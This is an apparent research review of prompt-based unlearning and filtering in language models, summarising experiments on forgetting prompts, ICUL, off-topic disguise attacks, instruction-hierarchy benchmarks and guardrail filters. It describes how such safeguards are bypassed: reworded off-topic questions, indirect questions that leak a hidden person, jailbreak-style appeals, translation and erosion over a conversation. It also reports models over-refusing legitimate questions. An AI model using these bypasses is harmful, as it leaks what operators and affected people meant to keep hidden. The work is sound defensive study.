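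Prompt-based unlearning can score well on an ordinary benchmark and still fail on indirect questions. On WPU, the set of questions about real people, the instruction lowered Qwen's ROUGE-L score for the forgotten people from 1.000 to 0.115, which looks like successful suppression. Yet the same model with the same kind of instruction leaked badly on indirect questions about Harry Potter, though the comparison is rough because the targets and the measure were different.

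### How much the scores can support

The experiment is too small for precise comparisons. Each class had only three questions, so a single answer could greatly change a score.

The classes also differ in more than one respect. One "plain" question asks for notable Slytherin characters, which is indirect because it names no target, yet Snape, Malfoy and Riddle are obvious answers. One indirect question asks the model not to give the character's name, which makes it easier to pass. The questions that follow the 128 pairs are different from the plain ones, so we can't tell how much of the lower score comes from the pairs. Only the translated questions clearly repeat the plain set.

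Sanyal and Mandal's experiment omits two of the classes described above, simple paraphrases and role-play. The two jailbreak openings they print are both emotional appeals. They took the first opening from Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, an earlier attempt to broaden the testing of unlearning methods. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence on whether role-play defeats a forgetting prompt.

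Sanyal and Mandal ran each question three times and kept the best score, which is the wrong choice for a security test because a user can ask again. Suppose a model leaks in half of its runs, independently each time. All three runs leak with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, so the best score of the three usually reflects a safe answer. But a user who asks three times has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one leak. The true scores are probably worse than the published ones.

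The scores also don't fit the scale of 1 to 5 that Sanyal and Mandal describe, since many are above 5 and some of ALU's are above 9. Doubling the ratings wouldn't explain this, because the lowest possible score would then be 2, and Llama scored 1.0 after the prepended pairs. A scale from 1 to 10 seems most likely. The averages don't fit the description either, because the mean of three whole or half ratings must be a multiple of one sixth, and GPT-4o's unrounded scores on plain questions include 8.125 and 5.375. Either there were more ratings than Sanyal and Mandal describe, or the judge used finer steps.

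The ratings may not measure only leaks. Sanyal and Mandal attribute a drop in ALU's score on jailbreak prompts to lower-quality answers, but quality shouldn't affect the score if the judge rated only references to targets. GPT-4o also judged its own answers, and nobody has checked whether it rated them more favorably.

Sanyal and Mandal describe the work of Thaker and colleagues as using a second model to check answers. But the prompt they print for their "Guardrail" comparison is a plain instruction with no filter, so its scores are not evidence about filters. ICUL, the other comparison method, is used very differently here from how it was originally, since a fictional character has no label to change. Its low scores may therefore reflect a poor fit as much as a weak defence.

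The published answers about Krum are still good evidence that both prompts can fail on an innocent question, because anyone can see that the answers include Hermione's name. The experiment gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

### Assistants told to stay on topic

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem on a far larger scale. The researchers used prompts to turn general models into 21 assistants, each with a narrow job such as booking medical appointments, and measured how often the assistants answered questions they should have refused. Each prompt described the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't discuss, how to resist manipulation and what to reply when a question was out of bounds. It also included examples of good answers and refusals. These prompts gave much more guidance than the instruction in the Harry Potter experiment.

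Lei and colleagues took 3,351 off-topic factual questions from MMLU and asked each assistant to answer them directly. They then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite every question for each assistant so that it looked like part of that assistant's job. For example, the appointment assistant refused to convert a mixed number into an improper fraction, but answered when the same problem appeared as part of a compliance audit. A second model, Mistral-24B, judged that 98.55% of the rewrites kept the content of the original question.

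The questions themselves were harmless, so a model's safety training was unlikely to make it refuse them. That makes the test a fairly clean measure of the prompt's influence. Many forgetting targets are also harmless, since safety training doesn't generally stop models from discussing topics like a novelist's birthplace.

Lei and colleagues also gave each assistant 50 legitimate questions, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The English results include the following:

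| Model | Legitimate questions accepted (%) | Direct off-topic questions refused (%) | Disguised off-topic questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
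| Mean of the 12 open models in the main comparison | 88.2 | 69.7 | 25.8 |

On average, the open models refused 69.7% of the direct questions but only 25.8% of the disguised versions. Llama-3.3 70B refused almost none of the disguised versions.

Two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, held up much better. They refused at least 95% of the questions in both forms while still accepting nearly all the legitimate ones. These results are hard to reconcile with Lei and colleagues' conclusion that all the models they evaluated are "highly operationally unsafe". Both models date from 2025, and nothing here suggests that their successors would do worse. Prompts can control some models much more reliably than the Harry Potter experiment suggests.

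But a high score on this static test doesn't mean that a model can resist a determined user, because the questions don't change in response to a refusal. Lei and colleagues call the disguised questions "adaptive" because they match each assistant's job. In a separate demonstration, they disguised an off-topic programming question further and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer it, but they withheld the details for safety reasons.

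*OffTopicEval* also tests prompts that keep an assistant on topic by forbidding everything outside a narrow area, whereas a forgetting prompt forbids only a narrow target. Unlike the question about Krum, its disguised questions still contain the forbidden question, which a model can recognise if it ignores the surrounding story. The test therefore provides good evidence about rewording and role-play but little about indirect questions.

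### Languages, conversations and reminders

Lei and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese and Hindi. On average, the 12 open models refused 64.5% of direct off-topic questions in Chinese and 69.6% in Hindi, so translation alone made little difference. They refused 33.5% of the disguised questions in Chinese and 44.2% in Hindi, both higher than in English.

This seems to contradict the Harry Potter experiment, where translation usually lowered the scores. One reason may be that translation weakened the disguise, since Lei and colleagues translated the rewritten questions from English. Some models also refused more questions of every kind after translation. For example, Mistral-24B accepted 73.1% of legitimate questions in English but 49.0% in Hindi. Translation can't be a dependable attack if its effect varies this much between models.

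Most of these tests used single questions, so they probably overstate how well prompts hold up in a conversation. Lei and colleagues tested what happens after a failure. They gave a human-resources assistant a disguised off-topic question that it was likely to answer, then asked it other off-topic questions. Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of direct questions with no earlier failure, but only 53.0% after one. Its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%. All five models tested refused fewer disguised questions after a failure, although two still refused about 99% of direct ones.

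The human-resources assistant was an easier case, as these models refused far more disguised questions there than on average across all 21 assistants. Even so, one successful question seems to make the next more likely to succeed, so a user who gets one fact about a hidden person may get several more.

Letting a model reason before it answered had no consistent effect on how often it refused disguised questions. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models easier to fool, and this was true of several versions of Qwen-3. With reasoning, the 32B version's refusal rate fell from 17.5% to 3.9%. But the 30B version's rate rose from 24.0% to 93.1%, and the 4B version's rose from 9.1% to 49.1%.

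A reminder placed after the user's message helped much more. Lei and colleagues tried one that told the model to return to its original instructions before answering, which raised the average refusal rate for disguised questions across five open models from 30.1% to 86.2%. A reminder to reduce the question to its simplest form and then respond raised the average to 58.9%.

The reminder about the original instructions made some models refuse far more legitimate questions. With it, Gemma-3 27B accepted 37.1% of them, down from 73.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. But Llama-3.3 70B improved from 4.2% to 85.4% on disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of legitimate ones. An operator would therefore have to test the reminder on their own model before relying on it. Lei and colleagues wrote the disguised questions before adding the reminders, so they didn't test questions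 from users who knew about the reminders.

### Other recent tests

Few evaluations from 2025 and 2026 test a forgetting prompt. The rerun by Kim and colleagues did, and the plain instruction to forget made leaks on indirect questions more common. The rerun covered only one small model, but its result agrees with the Harry Potter experiment, where the instruction also offered little protection when the question didn't name its target.

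Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning via Post Judgment and Multi-Round Thinking*, tested methods that decide what to block by looking at the user's prompt. Adding a simple prefix to the question increased leaks about fictitious people up to 1,150-fold. An increase that large is possible only if very little leaked before, so it's difficult to judge the danger from the ratio alone. For hazardous knowledge, composite questions raised accuracy from 24.9%, about chance, to as much as 67.0%. That is close to what Thaker and colleagues measured for an unprotected model on WMDP's biology questions, although the two figures may come from different models and questions.

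Researchers now sometimes test weight-changing methods with the same kinds of question. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their method with changed formats, other languages and jailbreak-style questions, and report that it stayed stable. But all the unlearning methods they compared it with also change the weights, so an operator who can only use a prompt can learn little from the comparison.

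## Why a forgetting prompt covers fewer questions than it should

Indirect questions, disguised questions and long conversations expose different weaknesses in a forgetting prompt, but a single argument could account for all of them. It has four premises:

1. The knowledge is still in the model's weights, and the model still works out the answer.
2. An instruction or a few examples fit more than one rule about what to withhold.
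3. The model often applies a rule tied to surface cues, such as a name or the format of a question.
4. The user's text shares the context with the operator's prompt and can outweigh it.

If all four premises are true, a prompt should work best on questions like the ones its author had in mind and less well on others. Tests have found roughly this. But some of the premises have much better support than others. Researchers have measured how often user text overrides an operator's rules, while the claim about surface cues is mostly an inference from the errors models make.

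### The model still works out the answer

The knowledge certainly stays in the weights, but it is less clear that the model still retrieves it while the prompt is in place. The prompt affects the model's calculations from the first layer onwards, so it could in principle stop the model from retrieving that knowledge.

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral-7B to reply "forgot" whenever the answer is a word that the operator has placed between two tags in the prompt. If the tagged word is "Paris", the model should reply "forgot" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, but if the tagged word is "Japan", it should answer "Paris" as usual.

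A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. Takashiro and colleagues read the hidden states with a technique called the logit lens:

$$\text{logitlens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LN}(h_l)\,W_u\big)$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, and LN rescales it. The model normally applies the matrix $W_u$ after its last layer to score every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $l$.

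Whether the tags contained "Paris" or "Japan", the lens showed "Paris" as the model processed the end of the user's turn. "Forgot" ranked first only in the last layer, at the last token before the reply. Averages over a set of questions about world facts showed a similar pattern. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

Their summary scores, based on counts of the layers in which the right answer was the top prediction, are less convincing. For models trained on questions about real authors by either of two standard methods, the scores were between 0.14 and 0.42 on world facts, but only 0.02 to 0.06 on further questions about authors. If these are average counts, as the published formula suggests, the right answer usually wasn't the top prediction in any layer. If they are shares of the layers, 0.42 would mean about 13 of Mistral's 32 layers.

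A low score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. When Takashiro and colleagues trained only the last layer, the score was 0.00 in nearly every test, which they interpret as aggressive forgetting. But this training doesn't change the earlier layers, so it can't have removed knowledge from them. The lens probably fails to detect the answer in these cases.

All these models had been fine-tuned to forget on command, and the experiment didn't test models that were only prompted to forget. The finding plausibly applies to them too, since an ordinary model hasn't been trained to block a fact before it reaches the last layer.

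Stored knowledge does no harm unless the model reveals it. The first premise therefore explains why leaks are possible, but not why a particular question causes one.

This problem may not be limited to prompts. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) note in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* that even after unlearning methods change a model's weights, a user can sometimes bring the knowledge back by describing the forgotten subject in the prompt.

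### Three refusals and two rules

Suppose an operator wants to hide the invented novelist Marta Oliveira, and puts three worked examples in the prompt. In each one, the model refuses to answer:

- Where was Marta Oliveira born?
- Which books has Marta Oliveira written?
- What prizes has Marta Oliveira won?

At least two rules fit these examples. One is to refuse if her name appears in the question. The other is to refuse if the answer would reveal something about her. The rules give different results on new questions:

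| New question | Refuse if the name appears | Refuse if the answer reveals the target |
|---|---|---|
| Is Marta Oliveira married? | Refuses | Refuses |
| Who wrote *The Tin Harbour*? | Answers, and leaks her name | Refuses |
| How many letters are there in "Marta Oliveira"? | Refuses for no good reason | Answers |
| What is the capital of Portugal? | Answers | Answers |

An operator who tests the prompt only with the questions about her marriage and about Portugal will get a perfect score under either rule. Most unlearning benchmarks are similar, because their forget questions name the target and their retain questions are about something else.

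Adding more examples of the same kind wouldn't help. Call the name rule $A$, the rule about revealing answers $B$, and the examples $D$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Both rules predict a refusal in all three examples, so the first fraction on the right is 1. The examples therefore leave the odds between the rules unchanged, as would 300 refusals that all named her. A single refusal to say who wrote *The Tin Harbour* would rule out the name rule, because it is impossible under that rule. Language models may not reason this way, but no learner can tell from these examples alone which rule is right.

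Even with that fourth example, the prompt is ambiguous. The rule "refuse if the question contains her name or the title of her book" fits all four examples but would let through a question about famous writers from Porto. An operator who relies on examples has to think of each kind of indirect question in advance.

Refusing everything would also fit the three refusals, and models sometimes do something close to this. Takashiro and colleagues gave unmodified models an instruction with five worked examples, at least one of which showed something to forget. They then tested the models on world facts:

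| Model, with five examples in the prompt | Said "forgot" when it should (%) | Answered correctly when it should (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 95.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.4 | 36.8 |

Llama-2-7B answered 43.6% of the questions in the last column correctly with an ICUL prompt, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain its low score there. The two Llama models appear to have learned to say "forgot" to almost anything, while Mistral rarely said it when it should have. Prompts of the same design therefore produced opposite errors in different models, which is fairly direct evidence that a few examples don't determine which rule a model will follow.

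An operator can write the rule down, for example "Reveal nothing about Marta Oliveira, even if the question does not name her." This is much less ambiguous than three refusals and probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise which questions the rule covers.

### What changes when ICUL loses a part

ICUL is a useful case because Pawelczyk and colleagues ran ablations on it, changing one part of the method at a time to see what each part contributed. They tried to make the 1.1-billion-parameter Bloom model, trained on film reviews, forget a single review.

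The first variant kept the review's original label, so every example in the context was correct. LiRA-Forget, a test for traces of training, still detected the review. Showing the model examples was therefore not enough, and the wrong label was essential.

Next they flipped the label of a random training review instead of the one to be forgotten. This worked substantially worse than the full method when the tester allowed a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

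Pawelczyk and colleagues also varied the number of correctly labelled examples. With only two, the wrong label had too much influence and made the model too doubtful about the review. The test's AUC, an overall measure of detection for which guessing gives 0.5, was 0.67, compared with 0.58 when they did nothing. A context with two correct examples therefore made the review easier to detect. Four or six correct examples worked best, and they didn't try more than six.

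These results suggest that ICUL works item by item. This suits its original purpose, since an operator who deletes one customer's review doesn't want to change how the model classifies the others. But it is a bad sign for anyone who wants to hide a whole subject. If a wrong label on one review has little effect on how the model classifies another, a wrong answer to one question about Marta Oliveira may have little effect on how it answers the next question about her.

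But this goes beyond what the ablations show. Two random film reviews have little in common, while two questions about the same novelist share a name and much of their context. A reworded version of a listed question is even closer to the original. Its result should presumably fall between those for the listed item and a random one, but Pawelczyk and colleagues tested only those two extremes.

A similar problem may arise with long lists of targets. Sanyal and Mandal made three lists of 1,000 names, with 20, 50 and 100 real targets, and filled the rest with random names from the US census. They then tested Qwen-2.5 14B with 20 questions about the real targets. ICUL leaked more as the share of real targets fell, especially when only 20 names were real.

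In all three lists, 999 of the names are irrelevant to a question about one person, so any trouble the model has finding the relevant entry doesn't explain why the mix should matter. NPO, a method that changes the model's weights instead of giving it a list to read, also leaked information about nearly all of the 20 targets. With only 20 questions, part of the pattern could be chance. The paper's text says that the real targets came from WPU, but the figure caption names TOFU.

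Sanyal and Mandal also report that a plain prompt held up well on WPU as the number of real targets rose from 20 to 100. They attribute this to recent models' ability to search a long context. Long lists therefore don't make every kind of prompt fail, though they seem to be a problem for ICUL.

### Names and formats as cues

The pattern of models' mistakes suggests that they rely on surface cues. In the rerun by Kim and colleagues, the plain instruction reduced leaks only when the question named the author, as would happen if the model were responding only to the name. The instruction about weapons lowered scores on MMLU about as much as on hazardous biology, perhaps because the model was reacting to the multiple-choice format both tests share. Models also refused about twice as many disguised questions when Lei and colleagues told them to simplify the question first.

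None of these experiments isolates the cue. That would require asking for the same fact with and without the name, and also putting the name into harmless questions, like the one about counting letters. If a model refused to count the letters but identified the author of *The Tin Harbour*, it would be responding to the name. Until someone runs such a test on a forgetting prompt, the third premise is a plausible but unproven explanation of the errors.

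Fine-tuning results suggest that models can do better. The question about the Eiffel Tower doesn't contain the word "Paris", so the models fine-tuned by Takashiro and colleagues couldn't succeed by looking for the target in the question. On world facts, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B correctly said "forgot" 92.3% of the time and answered 42.7% of the other questions correctly, about as many as with the ICUL prompt. It had evidently learned a rule about answers, which shows that even a small model from 2023 can apply such a rule after fine-tuning.

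Many of the same failures could also happen because the model has exactly the right rule but doesn't notice in time that it applies. With the question about Krum, for instance, Hermione's name comes up only as the model describes the evening, after it has already started to answer. Better wording in the prompt might not fix this problem. The existing tests can't distinguish between a model that notices too late and one that follows a rule based on names.

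*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested whether better wording helps with a related problem. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under various system prompts (the operator's text at the start of the context). Some of the safe requests only looked dangerous, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program might, so a model that relied on surface cues would refuse too many safe requests.

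They used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A higher $d'$ means that the model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower $c$ means that it is quicker to refuse requests of both kinds.

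Each prompt came in three versions. The vague version only named a priority, such as safety. The explicit version added conditions for applying it, and the most detailed version also added instructions for cases of doubt. Compared with the vague version, the most detailed one made models more willing to refuse ($c$ fell from 0.506 to 0.363) but hardly any better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones ($d'$ was 2.36 for the vague version and 2.41 for the most detailed). A model with exactly these average values would go from refusing 75% of unsafe requests to refusing 80%, and from refusing 4.6% of safe requests to refusing 5.8%.

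If forgetting works the same way, a more explicit prompt would reduce leaks mainly by causing more over-refusal. But the wording of a forgetting prompt could matter more, because models can learn who the target is only from the prompt. They learn to recognise unsafe requests in training, so a prompt may have little to add there. The measurements are also rough. A human checker agreed with the automatic labels on only 68.6% of a sample of 105 responses, and the three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each received only 28 to 30 requests.

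### When the user's text outweighs the prompt

A chat model receives the operator's system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part begins. Developers train models to give the operator's text priority, but the markers don't enforce it. Two studies from 2025 found this training unreliable. One of them, *Control Illusion*, tested pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to answer only in English and to answer only in French. Models did not consistently follow the system prompt, even in conflicts this simple.

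*IHEval* (2025) found no noticeable improvement from explicitly telling models to prioritize the system message, then the user's message, then the conversation history, and then tool outputs.

Models seem to detect the conflict, despite their difficulty resolving it. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) trained simple classifiers on models' internal states and found signals about a conflict in early layers. These signals were stronger for conflicts between system and user text than for conflicts involving social cues, such as an appeal to authority or majority opinion. Yet the models resolved only the social conflicts consistently, generally by following the cue.

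More recent models do considerably better. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system and user text. The conflicts involve rules about format, permitted topics, accuracy, disclosure and tool use. Some users ask directly for what the rule forbids, while others ask indirectly, for instance by requesting "a couple of examples" when the rule forbids the word "example".

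The first three columns below give the share of cases in which models kept to the operator's rule. The last column covers only outright requests, and compares a short statement of the rule with one that also tells the model to ignore attempts to override it:

| Model | All rules (%) | Topic and stance (%) | Disclosure (%) | Short rule → strengthened rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 95.5 | 98.4 → 100.0 |
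| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 93.5 → 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 97.7 | 96.0 | 91.9 → 98.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 98.9 | 68.5 | 96.4 → 96.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 95.4 | 70.7 | 70.1 → 88.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 72.6 | 56.0 | 33.1 → 70.6 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 78.3 → 93.2 |

Topic and disclosure rules are the most similar to a forgetting prompt. Models followed topic rules quite reliably, but on average they broke disclosure rules in nearly one case in five. A high overall score can mislead an operator. Grok 4.20, for example, did very well on topic rules but poorly on disclosure rules.

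Strengthening the rule helped much more here than the general statement of priorities did in *IHEval*. This may be partly because the models were newer, but the added text also reinforced one particular rule. An even stricter version that also prescribed the exact refusal averaged only 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. Models had to use the prescribed wording to pass, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that they broke the original rule more often. An operator who wants a uniform reply such as "I have no information about that" should probably check that the model gives it.

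The evidence for the fourth premise is therefore good, at least for weaker models. It also fits Lei and colleagues' finding that a reminder placed after the user's message greatly increased refusals of disguised questions. The models could evidently recognise most of those questions as off-topic, but the original instruction had too little influence by the time they answered. A long run of examples in the user's message can also make a model follow its instructions less closely.

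But many failures of forgetting prompts don't involve conflicting instructions. The question about Krum doesn't ask the model to ignore its instructions, and even a perfectly obedient model could name Hermione if it didn't recognize that the instruction applied. Reliable obedience would help against jailbreak framings, but much less against indirect questions.

### Whether stronger models would solve the problem

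The results from *IH-Benchmark*, where the closed models averaged 88.7% and the open ones 78.6%, support the objection that the models' limited capability is at fault rather than prompting itself. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the choice of model affected $d'$ far more than the choice of prompt. In earlier tests of forgetting prompts, better models also usually followed the prompts better.

Model size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Gemma 4 31B did far better than Qwen 3 235B, which has more than seven times as many parameters. Training in how to treat instructions probably matters more. ICUL also affected a model with only 1.1 billion parameters, which is surprising if capability alone explains the results, because earlier studies had suggested that only large models respond to flipped labels.

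A stronger model should be better at resisting a user's instructions and at seeing through a disguise. It may also be better at guessing which rule the operator intended. In Bayes' rule, it would have better prior odds, $P(A)/P(B)$, because it has a better idea of what operators usually want. It would then be less likely to choose the wrong rule, even though the examples would be just as ambiguous.

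However, a stronger model usually knows more, so it has more facts to hide and more ways to connect them. GPT-4o scored best with a plain instruction in the Harry Potter experiment, but it still did much worse on indirect questions than on direct ones. The most capable models of 2026 have done well in tests of obedience, but those tests didn't involve hiding knowledge. Limited capability probably explains a large share of the failures, but it is unclear how many would remain with the best current models.

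### Whether more examples would help

ICUL improved when Pawelczyk and colleagues raised the number of correct examples from two to four or six, but those examples corrected the model's confidence about a review that was already on the list. They didn't extend the forgetting to other questions, and using 50 or 500 might not either.

Takashiro and colleagues provide a partial test, because fine-tuning lets a model learn from many more examples than most operators would put in a prompt. They trained models on 600 samples about the lives, work and deaths of famous people, then tested them on similar questions and on world facts. The figures are for LoRA, an economical kind of fine-tuning:

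| Model | Said "forgot" when it should, similar questions (%) | Said "forgot" when it should, world facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 14.5 |

With hundreds of examples, forgetting was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of question but failed on most others. Training on the smaller set of questions about real authors carried over to world facts much better, with 85.5% for Llama-2-7B. So the choice of examples seems to matter more than their number, as the toy case would suggest. Peng and colleagues similarly say that prompts are often specific to one scenario and may not generalise, but they don't test this.

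An operator would therefore do better to add a few examples that distinguish between the possible rules, such as a refusal to name the author of *The Tin Harbour* and a normal answer to the question about counting letters. These should help with questions of the same kinds. They can't help much with connections the operator doesn't know about, and a model trained on much of the internet may have learned many of those.

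## Filters on the question and on the answer

A filter, rather than the model, decides what to withhold, so it still works if the model gives the user's text too much weight or applies the wrong rule. It may be as simple as a list of forbidden words, or it may be a second language model that checks the text for the operator. A filter can only judge the text it receives, and the question and the answer often reveal different information.

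### What each filter misses

Suppose the operator who wants to hide the invented novelist Marta Oliveira blocks any text that contains her name:

| Question | Model's answer | Filter on the question | Filter on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Marta Oliveira born? | Porto | Blocks | Misses |
| Who wrote *The Tin Harbour*? | Marta Oliveira | Misses | Blocks |
| Where was the author of *The Tin Harbour* born? | Porto | Misses | Misses |

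An input filter lets through an innocent question even when the answer is revealing. It would have passed the question about Viktor Krum's evening at the ball, while an output filter would have caught Hermione's name in the reply. But an output filter can miss a short answer that is revealing only when combined with the question. It would pass "Porto", for example, because the word alone doesn't disclose anything about Marta Oliveira.

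The last question in the table gets past both filters. A filter that read the question and answer together would help only if it could also identify the author of *The Tin Harbour*. The operator would need a filter that already has information about the target, or would need to put the facts in the filter's prompt. Either way, a second system would hold the information that the first is supposed to hide. Thaker and colleagues also mention that a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patient records may not be able to use GPT-4 as a filter, because it would have to send private data to another company.

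### Four output filters on TOFU

The plain instruction had no effect on TOFU, so Thaker and colleagues tried four ways of checking the model's answers. The first two gave a language model the list of authors to forget and asked whether the answer contained information about any of them, using GPT-4 in one case and Llama-2-7B in the other. The third was a classifier head, a small layer trained on top of Llama-2-7B with the rest of its weights frozen. The fourth was a keyword match on the authors' names.

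These are the results for the largest forget set, which has 20 authors:

| Filter | Forget questions blocked (%) | Other questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 92.2 | 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B with a prompt | 92.5 | 21.2 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier head | 97 | 93 |
| Keyword match | 92 | 100 |

The two prompted models looked equally good on the forget questions, but Llama-2-7B also blocked most of the harmless answers. With only two authors on the list, it still answered 75.3% of the other questions correctly, but with ten authors this fell to 9.9%. Thaker and colleagues leave open whether the length of the list or the particular names caused the drop.

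Training the classifier head largely solved the problem and needs only one GPU, so a hospital could run it on its own premises. GPT-4's result may generalize less well to other data. GPT-4 wrote the TOFU biographies, and Thaker and colleagues suggest that this may have helped it judge them well.

The keyword match was the most accurate filter overall on this measure, mainly because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, and finding that name is almost all the filter has to do. The score is therefore little evidence of how well it handles indirect questions, which are written without the name. In tests by Kim and colleagues, even a trained classifier that screened the question stopped few leaks from indirect questions.

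The keyword match also made TOFU's truth ratio undefined. The ratio divides by the probability that the model gives a paraphrase of the right answer, and most of those paraphrases contain the author's name. The filter blocks them, so their probability becomes zero. Thaker and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers should try such simple filters first, to check whether their questions and measures still make sense.

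### A new format, a new filter

None of these output filters would work on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, because the model answers with only a letter. A "C" could answer a question about growing a pathogen or one about photosynthesis. Thaker and colleagues therefore filtered the questions instead.

Their first version asked Llama-2-7B whether the question would be appropriate for a general college exam in biology or computer science. If not, the system told the main model to give a random incorrect answer. This would also have produced wrong answers to questions about history or law, which don't belong in such an exam. So they added an earlier step that checks whether the question is about topics such as biology and computer science, and lets the main model answer normally if it isn't.

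The two-step filter lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 47.5%, about as much as the plain instruction did. But it lowered general accuracy on MMLU only from 58.1% to 56.6%, far less than the instruction did. Of the model's accuracy above random guessing, the filter removed 42% on the biology questions and less than 5% on MMLU. It is much more precise than the instruction, probably because it leaves harmless questions untouched.

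The filter still missed many hazardous questions. If the main model guessed at random on blocked questions, the filter would have to block about 42% of the biology questions to produce this score. RMU lowered accuracy much more.

The filter also hurt open-ended conversation, which MMLU doesn't measure. The score on MT-Bench, which does, fell from 7.33 to 6.48, compared with 6.81 for the plain instruction and 7.10 for RMU. One possible reason is that the filter made the model answer wrongly when requests for programming help didn't look like exam questions.

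Thaker and colleagues warn that a new question format may need a new guardrail. This is difficult for an operator because users choose the format. A filter that works on full sentences can fail when a user asks for a yes or no.

### When the list of targets keeps growing

In 2026, Pan and Wang tested both kinds of filter as baselines for their method, ICCU. Requests arrived one at a time, and each filter had to cover the new request and all earlier ones. Pan and Wang applied every filter to the question, including those that Thaker and colleagues had applied to the answer.

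On TOFU, with all 20 authors' names in the filter's prompt, Llama-3-8B blocked 50.7% of the forget questions and 14.8% of the others. Llama-2-7B blocked only 18.0% and 1.8%. A keyword search for the names would have found most of the forget questions, since nearly all of them include the author's name.

Llama-2-7B blocked nearly everything when it checked answers but almost nothing when it checked questions. The signal-detection measure $d'$, which shows how well a model separates harmful from harmless text regardless of how readily it blocks, is about 0.6 for Llama-2-7B on answers, 1.2 for Llama-2-7B on questions, and 4.0 for GPT-4 on answers. Llama-2-7B therefore separated the two poorly in both positions, and the change of position and wording mostly shifted it from blocking too often to blocking too rarely.

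The trained classifier did far better on the original questions, blocking 100% of the forget questions and none of the others. Pan and Wang attribute part of this to overfitting, which means that the classifier had learned details of its training questions that don't carry over to new ones. Their tests with changed wording support this:

| Version of the questions | Forget questions blocked by the classifier (%) |
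|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 |
| Paraphrased | 92.0 |
| French | 49.2 |
| Portuguese | 11.5 |
| Russian | 11.3 |

The classifier must have relied on more than names. French and Portuguese use the same alphabet as English, so most of the names presumably stayed the same, yet the classifier missed most of the Portuguese questions. An operator could translate every question into English before checking it, or train the classifier in several languages, but would have to anticipate the problem.

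Pan and Wang also ran the two-step WMDP filter, with its prompts unchanged, on newer models:

| Questions refused (%) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (should be high) | 39.5 | 47.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (should be high) | 63.7 | 59.6 |
| WMDP chemistry (should be high) | 32.8 | 75.7 |
| MMLU (should be low) | 14.5 | 28.4 |

The larger and newer model refused twice as many of the general questions. The original Llama-2-7B filter must have been more lenient with MMLU, because blocking 14.5% of the questions would have lowered the main model's score by about 5 to 8 points, and it fell by only 1.5. The big difference in chemistry may come from the prompt, which mentions biology and computer science but leaves the model to decide whether chemistry counts. A prompted filter's behavior therefore depends on the model running it, as a forgetting prompt's does, so an operator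 who upgrades the model has to test the filter again.

### Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

Benchmarks contain a far larger share of questions about the target than an operator would see in practice, so their scores don't directly measure how a filter would perform in deployment. TOFU's largest forget set is 10% of the data, while a real chatbot might get one question in a thousand about anything it is meant to withhold.

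Take a service that receives 1,000,000 questions, of which 1,000 concern a target, and give it a filter as accurate as GPT-4 was on TOFU:

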